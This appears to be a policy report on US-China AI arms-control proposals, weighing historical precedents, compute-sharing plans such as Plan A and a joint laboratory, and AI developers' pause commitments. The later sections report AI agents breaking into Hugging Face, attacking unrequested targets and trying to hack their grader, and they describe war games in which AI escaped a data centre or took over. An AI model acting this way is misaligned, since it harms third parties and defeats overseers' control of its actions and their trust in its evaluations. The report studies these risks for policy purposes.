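A fairer order might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which introduces Soviet documents from the time, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The US navy did little to reassure them when it tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that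 radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Public support for an AI treaty might be equally shallow.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to build a shield against nuclear missiles. The United States led in the computers and sensors that a shield would need, but nobody knew whether one could work. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to shoot down the few Soviet missiles that survived. They also feared an expensive new race in space weapons.

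Reagan said he would share the missile shield. In a July 1986 letter to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, he proposed that both sides limit themselves to research and testing until 1991. After that, a side that wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two sides had not agreed on a plan after two years, either could deploy on its own, so the Soviet Union would have had a right to negotiate but no guarantee of receiving any benefits.

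The two leaders met in Reykjavik that October and came close to agreeing to eliminate all their ballistic missiles, and perhaps all their nuclear weapons, within ten years. Gorbachev wanted tests of space-based defences confined to the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal. When Reagan repeated his offer to share, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery.

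Gorbachev judged Reagan's offer to share technology by what the United States was already withholding. China could reasonably judge an American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence the same way if Washington banned the sale of chips. The technology Reagan offered also did not exist yet, and he would have had to keep his word when the United States had the least to fear from breaking it. Delaney raises the same problem with American promises about superintelligence.

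Cooperation continued after the failure. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to the shield, which the United States never built or shared. That year the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles and gave each side a way to check that the other had complied.

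### Civilian nuclear help in return for restraint

President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then gave other countries research reactors, fuel and training for civilian use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tied such help to a promise, checked by inspectors, not to acquire nuclear weapons. The leaders were far ahead of most other countries, which had no weapons programme. Many of those countries worried that the treaty would hold back their industries and make their inferior status permanent, and some feared that a neighbour would cheat.

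Countries that received nuclear help could misuse it. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iraq had, and it still came very close to building a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991.

But countries that relied on foreign help also risked losing it. In the mid-1970s, the United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors, and South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was also important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons. Ukraine is a doubtful example, because it also received security assurances and compensation for the warheads it gave up.

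President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed states might soon rise sharply. It did not, though this was probably due in part to American promises to defend allies. The statistical link between civilian nuclear help and weapons programmes, which Stafford and Trager also cite, is hard to interpret, because a government that already wanted a bomb had more reason to ask for reactors. The help seems to have made weapons easier to build while giving suppliers more influence over whether countries built them. The type of help mattered a great deal, because a power reactor that runs on imported fuel is much less useful for a weapons programme than a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium.

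Most of the recipients were also far behind the leaders, and many were allies. These cases provide little evidence about helping the closest rival, which is what selling advanced chips to China would do.

### Whether limits require parity

People often argue that rivals agree to limit arms only when they are roughly equal, because a leader will not give up its advantage and a follower will not make its inferiority permanent. If that is right, a leader that wants an AI agreement may first have to let its rival catch up, and sharing chips would be a quick way to do that.

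The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) seem to support the claim. In 1964 the United States, which had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side. The Soviet Union rejected the idea. By 1972 it had caught up, and the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers for five years and to limit their missile defences.

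Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead point to better surveillance. In 1964 the United States thought it needed inspectors on Soviet territory to check a freeze, and the Soviet Union would not admit them. By 1972 American satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines, so the United States dropped the demand. The 1972 agreement limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see launchers. But American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites in 1964, so the change was one of degree. Parity and better surveillance arrived during the same eight years, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which mattered more.

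The 1972 freeze was not strictly equal either. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States had more warheads and more long-range bombers, which the freeze did not cover.

The naval treaty is the clearest counterexample to the parity rule, since Japan accepted 60 percent of the American and British limits. Defenders of the rule could reply that Britain and the United States were equal and that Japan was the strongest power near its own coast, but this replaces parity with a weaker condition, that each side can defend what it cares about most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even more unequal, because it lets five members keep nuclear weapons while all the others agree to go without. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security policy magazine, lists preserving parity among the assumptions about arms control that need rethinking.

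Governments can also sign a treaty to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the 1972 limits on missile defence used them to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. A leader might therefore keep part of its lead under a treaty if the follower gained something else it valued.

A fleet 60 percent the size of America's was enough to defend Japan's waters because an attacking navy had to cross an ocean. No one knows of a comparable defensive advantage in AI, so China could not be confident that 60 percent of America's compute, let alone 10 percent, would protect it from an American superintelligence.

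### Inspections that help an attacker

Every arms agreement needs some way to detect cheating, but the information that reveals cheating can also help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, a country watching a rival for secret weapons building must learn enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose inspections deter cheating only if they would catch at least 60 percent of it, but any that caught more than 50 percent would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then no level of inspection works, even though both countries would prefer a deal to an arms race.

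In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspections would leave the inspecting country no worse off than it was without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of a race. In Gan's model, too, inspections limit a treaty only through their cost, which could include giving away secrets.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several periods:

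- **Between the wars:** The naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because spies and newspapers could see them being built. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspections, and Britain opposed these partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
- **Iraq in the 1990s:** Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as proof that he still had weapons programmes, which he had in fact suspended.
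- **The INF Treaty:** The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own secret plants. American engineers solved part of the problem with a scanner at the exit of one Soviet factory. It could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design.

The trade-off does not explain every failure. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of verification matter, and Stalin may not have been. Britain might also have used secrecy as an excuse to avoid limits it disliked for other reasons. Still, the INF case is strong evidence for the trade-off, because the United States and the Soviet Union had settled most of the treaty's other terms while still arguing about inspections.

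Inspectors who checked what a Chinese data centre was computing might learn where it was most vulnerable to sabotage, which is a greater risk for a country with few data centres. Inspectors in an American laboratory might learn how its best models work. They could take that knowledge home, which would spread the technology faster and shorten the American lead. A leader that opened its laboratories to inspection would in effect be sharing some of its research, even if it shared no chips.

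### How much four cases can show

Two of the four offers produced treaties, which is also the most likely result if a coin toss had decided each one, so these cases don't show how often such offers succeed. Japan's acceptance of a lower ratio does show that a follower can sign an unequal treaty, and the failure of the Baruch Plan shows that a large lead does not guarantee agreement.

The United States was the leader in all four cases, and the Soviet Union was the rival in two, so the results may reflect how those two governments behaved more than how leaders and followers behave in general. The cases are also famous, whereas a leader that quietly considered an offer and decided against it would leave little evidence for historians.

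No leader in these cases gave its main rival the technology they were competing over and then reached an agreement as a result. The United States offered to stop in 1921, its offers in 1946 and 1986 failed, and it gave civilian nuclear help mostly to countries that were far behind. Someone who wants to sell China advanced chips as a step towards an AI treaty cannot cite any of these cases as a precedent, though they do not show that the approach would fail.

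### How compute differs from ships and warheads

Compute grows much faster than a battle fleet. Under Hughes's plan, Japan would have needed almost six new battleships of the largest permitted size to match the United States, and each would have taken years to build in plain view. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in 20 months if it secretly kept adding chips while the leader added none. Unlike a battleship's tonnage, what a given chip can do also increases as algorithms improve, so a fixed ratio of chips might not preserve the balance of capability.

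Compute also has many civilian uses. Hughes left naval aircraft out of his plan because countries could easily convert commercial planes for military use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that the chances of controlling them depend on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions and how widely a country uses the technology.

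| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few barriers to a deal | Warships: deals are possible with little intrusive inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: countries need intrusive inspections but can accept them | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no deals |

AI chips seem to belong in the bottom right, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a more capable model, and an inspector would have to look closely at its most valuable work to tell which. But large data centres are easy to find, so a treaty limiting only the number of chips would be more like one limiting battleships. A treaty limiting how the chips were used would face the problems of limiting aircraft.

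Civilian use also makes stopping more expensive. Battleships cost taxpayers money and earned nothing, so finance ministers in 1921 had good reason to want a treaty. AI chips earn revenue, and their owners would resist a limit on buying more. But countries would not have to scrap their chips as they scrapped battleships, because companies could move the chips from capability research to serving customers.

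The warships also belonged to governments, so Hughes could offer to scrap American ones. A president who wanted to give up part of America's compute advantage would need the power to restrict private companies, and probably the money to compensate them. Companies also rent their chips across borders, so negotiators would have to decide whether a chip counts towards the total of the country where it sits, the country whose company owns it or the country whose developers use it. Hughes's plan dealt with a similar problem by forbidding the powers to sell warships to other navies or buy them from abroad.

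## Proposed agreements and how they divide compute

Proposals for an AI agreement between the United States and China are rarely as exact about chips as Hughes was about what each navy could keep, and they differ on whether the American compute advantage should survive. Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, would let China's share of compute grow but try to make that growth reversible. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib first proposed a joint laboratory with an equal split of compute, and later proposed using a threat to get China to agree to a deal. A proposal from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave the chips with their owners and forbid large training runs.

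### How Plan A divides compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the two countries make a deal shortly before AI would have reached superintelligence in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that they then raise a shared ceiling on capability and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. They use those systems for safety research until around 2040.

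Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a deal that would slow software progress but let compute grow about a hundredfold before 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips that the others cannot destroy, equal to what it had before the deal.

| Share of world compute | United States | China | Everyone else | US advantage over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
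| Before the deal, and in the reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
| In 2040 under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, says in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that America gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in compute, locking in "a bit of a compute advantage". The table shows that the remaining advantage would indeed be small. America would have over 4,000 times as much compute as before the deal, but China would have 25,000 times as much. If the two then raced, the square-root rule would make American research 1.3 times as fast as Chinese research, compared with 3.2 times before the deal. Kokotajlo adds that the exact terms are open to bargaining.

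To check compliance, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects to find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Companies would also publish almost everything about how they train their models, along with live logs of activity in their research data centres. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could speed up its research between visits.

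The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI at a time when most of the economy runs on it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of ordinary use stayed private.

### Why China might sign

Kokotajlo calls publishing American methods a serious concession, and it is one reason he thinks China might accept the deal. China would also avoid a race it expected to lose. Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as an enforced tie, which benefits whichever side is behind.

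But Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously now, and that they believe time is on their side. While both remain true, they have little reason to sign. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that they will change their minds. It points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, so an eight-month lag in AI might not persuade a rising power to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. The author who replied accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but said America would then have more. That is true, but both countries must want a treaty at the same time.

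### Whether the pause uses up the American lead

Critics argue that Plan A would give up the American lead for no lasting benefit, because everyone else would catch up while the leaders waited at the plan's ceiling. If the deal then failed, dozens of laboratories would be in a position to build superintelligence, instead of the few American companies that were before.

One of the scenario's authors replied to a reader that this charge holds only if nobody can detect secret projects that begin during the pause, and that by 2040 better monitoring and reliable lie detectors would have ruled out such projects. Even an undetected project would be slow, because the scenario gives it only about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half for AI research.

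The square-root rule allows a rough check. If the open projects were a year from superintelligence when they stopped, a secret effort with one two-hundredth of their research compute would need about 14 years, which agrees with the project's own estimate of more than a decade. But if speed grew only with compute to the power of 0.3, the lowest value considered earlier, the secret effort would need about five years, which is shorter than the slowdown. The size of the hidden stock is also uncertain. Many of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 will have worn out by 2030, but a secret effort with 1.6 million H100 equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range for that smuggling, would need only about eight years under the square-root rule.

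Smuggling is a problem even if China is honest. Kokotajlo points out that a government that doesn't know where its companies' smuggled chips are cannot prove it is not hiding them. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

The reply addresses the risk that a rival overtakes in secret, but it does not preserve the leader's advantage over rivals that follow the rules. Plan A deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, to avoid a world in which one company or government controls the only superintelligence. An American official who wants to keep a lead in capability therefore has a real reason to oppose the plan.

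### What happens if Plan A collapses

In Gan's main example, growing compute made a treaty unworkable after about 19 months, but Plan A has to hold for a decade. Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the same progress would take less than a day.

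Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which America and China can each destroy the other's new data centres. It has two versions, and Kokotajlo would use both. In one, each country's chips stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the other country. In the other, America builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia and China builds its own in a country such as Canada, where the rival could seize or wreck them without attacking the owner's homeland. If the new data centres were destroyed, only the reserves would survive, so a new race would start with roughly the compute of 2030.

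Forethought doubts that this would work in time. Inspectors might need days to confirm that one side was cheating, and by then the cheater could have finished its new model or copied it somewhere safe. The cheater might also have sent troops to guard its data centres. Even a government that could press the button might not do so, because it would certainly lose its own data centres in return, along with the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace them. By the 2030s, these might make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here stop a government from punishing a cheat.

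The reserves make the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent against America, the leader, than against China, the follower, even though China needs the protection more. If America cheated and China retaliated, China's compute disadvantage would grow from 1.75:1 to 10:1, which would hurt its chances in the race that followed. If China cheated, America would regain its old advantage by retaliating. A government convinced that the cheater was about to lose control of a superintelligence would retaliate anyway, but a government that only suspected this might not. Splitting the reserves more equally would help China but would make Washington harder to persuade.

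Kokotajlo agrees that the costs are huge and says they should be, because otherwise governments would threaten to destroy chips over ordinary disputes such as tariffs. He argues that if other countries are not frightened enough to act, they have probably seen evidence that the risk is low. This assumes that they judge the evidence well, but his greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

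Experts may argue for weeks about whether an advance in AI is dangerous, whereas a nuclear launch shows up on radar. In one such dispute in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents settle the matter by bargaining and shouting. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty should supply rules for such disputes and that Plan A has no rules for what happens between argument and destruction. It adds that a government might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to safety, for example if its own economy depended less on AI than its rival's. The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal.

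### Plan A's fallbacks and variants

The label comes from Plans A to D, which the AI Futures Project used internally to sort strategies for building advanced AI. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* lists the scenario's other options as racing, sabotage, a slowdown and a shutdown.

Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have begun with domestic regulation in the US. Large AI companies use perhaps half their compute for research and training, and he would limit that share to 20 percent. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The three rates of diminishing returns considered earlier give 24, 37 and 47 percent, so his guess is reasonable. China would catch up a little, he says, but it copies so much from American companies that it would slow down too. He also thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the US had already restrained its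 own industry.

Forethought would reverse Plan A's main choice by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. With no stockpile of new chips, a collapse of the agreement would be less dangerous. Governments could still decide to build more chips later, whereas reducing an existing stock would mean destroying valuable property. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this variant, but he prefers the original because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The original's extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. The two versions would have opposite effects on America's compute advantage. A ban on new chips would hold its lead at about 10 to 1, which would make the agreement more stable but give China less reason to join.

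Plan S, a complete shutdown, is the most cautious fallback. Kokotajlo mainly objects that it would not last and that the race would then resume at full speed. In an online forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one reader suggested preventing this by destroying chip factories, the machines that equip them and much of the existing stock of chips. The reader estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which governments could use to revive the agreement. One of the scenario's authors called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more in a world with few others. The leader would also lose the most, since it owns most of what the treaty would destroy.

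### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that AI disarmament has no chance. A country that gives up nuclear warheads can spend the money on something useful, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth it would bring. They think sharing is more promising because one country's use of a model does not prevent another's, so a leader could bring its rival up to its own level while giving up almost nothing.

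A promise to share the best model would not be credible, since either country could keep it secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged laboratory enough money, talent and compute to stay ahead of everyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The countries would then split the compute for running the models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country with far fewer chips to run it on.

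That reasoning requires an equal split of each nation's total inference compute. If the two countries divided only the laboratory's own chips, America could still run many more copies of the model on the rest of its stock. By the earlier rough count, America had about 16.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 1.9 million. If each used half for inference, America would have to hand over about 3.7 million to make the shares equal, nearly twice China's entire stock. America could instead keep its existing chips and let China receive most of the new ones for a while, but it would still give up its advantage.

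China would have an obvious reason to accept, because it would get the best model and an equal ability to use it. America would have a weaker reason. It would avoid a dangerous race and a possible Chinese attack on its AI projects, but it would lose any chance of negotiating from a lead. If the two later quarrelled, both would have the model and the chips, and nothing in the proposal would restore America's lead.

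The laboratory's size also gives only limited protection against cheating by its members. Suppose it has 40 units of compute and each country has 30 for inference. Under the square-root rule, a country that secretly moved 10 of its units into research would work at half the laboratory's speed. That would leave it behind if it worked alone, but as a member it would also receive everything the laboratory discovered, so its secret research could put it in front. The countries would need inspectors to check how each of them used its inference chips, which brings back much of the verification problem that Goldstein and Salib hoped to avoid.

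Supporters of a joint laboratory expect it to take more care than two racing rivals would, which is likely, since neither country would fear losing to the other. The MIRI team objects that care would not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and an international body would not know either.

### Capping training and gathering the chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting AI progress, for decades if necessary. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that presses every other country to join.

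The agreement measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This hardware limit reinforces the training limits. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

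Better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, so the agreement also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to look for violations. This ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a researcher's ideas are much easier to hide than a data centre. The MIRI team accepts that the agreement would be less effective the longer governments waited, because AI would keep advancing.

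The leader would keep its chips and could use them to run existing models, but not to train much better ones. Its advantage would therefore still matter to its economy and perhaps its armed forces, but would do little to bring superintelligence closer. Over time, the follower might catch up in chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a companion draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presumes that members may buy AI chips from one another. It does not extend that presumption to chipmaking machines, in case a country builds up its own factories and then withdraws.

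If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also benefit members by letting only them own or operate the relevant chips and factories. China would have a seat beside the United States on the council that runs the agreement, and it would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence. But a ban on new training would preserve the present ranking of models. If American models were six months ahead when the ban began, they would stay ahead unless the United States shared them.

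A country that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then efforts to disrupt its work. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that gathering chips into declared sites would make them easier to destroy if a member kept violating the treaty. That may deter cheating, but it also gives a follower with few sites a reason to keep some secret. If the whole agreement failed, the United States would still have more chips than China, and both countries would have the safety research done in the meantime.

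The MIRI team concedes that its plan would give up America's technological lead and many of the benefits of better AI. Goldstein and Salib's case against disarmament applies to the loss of those benefits, but less strongly than it does to a total ban, because people could still use today's models and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

### Throttling as a threat

By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib had made a more coercive proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI if it would be left permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

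Japan accepted an unequal naval treaty, but the treaty left it able to defend its own waters. Gan's formulas give the argument more support, because a treaty lasted much longer when it guaranteed the follower half of the control than when it offered only the 40 percent the follower expected from a race. Threatening to slow China down while offering it equal benefits would also widen the gap between what China could expect from signing and from racing.

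Compute is an obvious thing to restrict, and China has shown that it cares about access to it. When the US and China held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, and that the talks made no meaningful progress. In December 2025, Carnegie suggested that the Trump administration could sell limited numbers of H200 chips to China and use each shipment as leverage, as it had done with chips for the Middle East.

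The United States has little compute left to throttle, because it already withholds its best chips from China and, since November 2026, has restricted Chinese companies' use of rented ones abroad. It would therefore mostly have to offer relief rather than threaten new limits. China also turned down the H200s, which suggests that it would bear some hardship to avoid depending on a supply that Washington can cut off. A threat to wider trade would hurt more, but China could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it has done before. China would also sign only if it believed the throttling would stop when it complied.

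### Trade it, freeze it or threaten with it

| Design | The leader's compute | Why the follower would sign | How the parties catch cheating | If the deal collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Grows, but the advantage falls from 10 to 1 to under 2 to 1 | Open research and a larger share of compute | Joint audits and published research logs | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres |
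| Joint laboratory | Shared for research, split about equally for running models | The best model and equal compute | The laboratory is meant to outrun any secret rival | Both keep the model and their chips |
| Throttling | A possible means of pressure | Refusing costs more, and the deal does not fix it in second place | Depends on the deal | The leader can throttle again |
| MIRI agreement | Stays with its owners in monitored sites, with large training runs banned | Nobody builds superintelligence first | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | The leader still has more chips |

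One way to compare these designs is by how well each country would do outside the agreement. Giving the follower chips makes it better off while it complies, but also improves its chance of winning if it stops. A freeze leaves the follower's position outside the agreement unchanged, so the leader must make membership attractive in some other way. A threat worsens that position, which does the leader little harm if the follower signs quickly but may start a trade war if the follower refuses.

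Plan A is the only one of the four proposals that tries to share chips without strengthening a follower that leaves the deal, since the new data centres are supposed to be destroyed if the deal collapses. If this worked, it would largely solve the leader's problem. But a government would have to wreck much of its own economy to carry out the destruction, and if the destruction failed, the sharing would become permanent. Forethought also worries that China would lose the hardware but keep the algorithms and chipmaking knowledge it had gained. Its industrial strength might then allow it to win the race that followed.

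Freezing the advantage therefore looks like the safer way to begin, because it preserves the response window and does not rely on an untested system for destroying data centres. The follower would need something in return, and access to finished models or a guaranteed share of AI's profits would strengthen it less outside the agreement than chips would. The leader would start by sharing whatever loses its value soonest if the follower leaves. The MIRI companion treaty's distinction between chips and chipmaking machines suggests how sharing could widen later, once inspectors can tell what the chips are doing.

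The weakness of a freeze is that China may reject a 10 to 1 ratio, however generous the benefits, if Goldstein and Salib are right that it will refuse any permanent second place. A timetable for narrowing the ratio, with each step depending on successful inspections, might overcome this objection. But it would resemble the Baruch Plan's stages, and China would have the same reason as the Soviet Union to doubt that the leader would complete them.

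### What a scenario can show

Writing a detailed scenario is a good way to test whether a plan holds together. Plan A is written year by year, so it had to specify how many chips a secret project could have, where data centres would go and what would happen to them in a crisis. This detail allowed critics to find the lopsided reserves and the lack of rules for disputes. The joint laboratory has attracted fewer such objections partly because the essay describing it is short.

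A scenario cannot show that governments would take the steps it describes. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing, says that America makes only good decisions in the story while other countries behave naturally. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that no president could reorganise the industry so quickly, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and the courts would hear challenges. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies.

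The project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began by assuming that America and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is modest evidence that such a deal would help, but it isn't evidence that the two countries would agree to one. In about two of the games, governments limited compute without finding out how developers used it. Safety research made little progress, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. MIRI's design includes much closer inspection, but a long halt could fail in the same way if it left researchers with too little to study.

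Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo cites a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if they do. In many of the games that began without a deal, American and Chinese players eventually agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, and often after an AI had escaped from a data centre.

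## What leading developers and governments have said and done about pausing

Every plan in the last section needs a leader willing to hold back. Since 2018, AI developers have promised to do so under certain conditions, but they have usually judged for themselves whether those conditions were met. In 2026 the heads of the largest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace, and Anthropic delayed a training run. The US government has been unwilling to slow down while China competes, and Chinese officials treated the American calls for restraint as an attempt to hold China back.

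### Early promises to stop

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stage of AI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

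Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing and use its staff and chips to help the project that was already ahead. OpenAI has never invoked it. In September 2026, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, yet OpenAI went on competing. It could do so without openly breaking its promise, because it decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI.

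In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind those models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

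The revised condition resembles the models of unilateral pausing, in which a leader has more room for caution than a follower. It is weak when several companies are almost level, because each can deny that it is the leader.

Elon Musk's record is a reason to be careful with such statements. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

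### The July statement and OpenAI's halt

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). IFP identifies three claims in the statement: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks.

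Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 people signed the statement, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei also signed, and Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company. But someone who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could also have signed, because the signatories requested only the ability to slow down later. They accepted that no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

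OpenAI had just paused model training on its own. Altman said the company had to do so after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the system that graded their work.

OpenAI paused after an accident, when continuing might have caused another, so its pause is weak evidence that a laboratory would stop because of a forecast. But it casts doubt on the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind, since OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 and was still one of the leaders at the end of the year.

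### Amodei's September plan

Amodei published his essay on September 12, a few days after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

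He ruled out a halt to training and proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each company gives a team of outside experts the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
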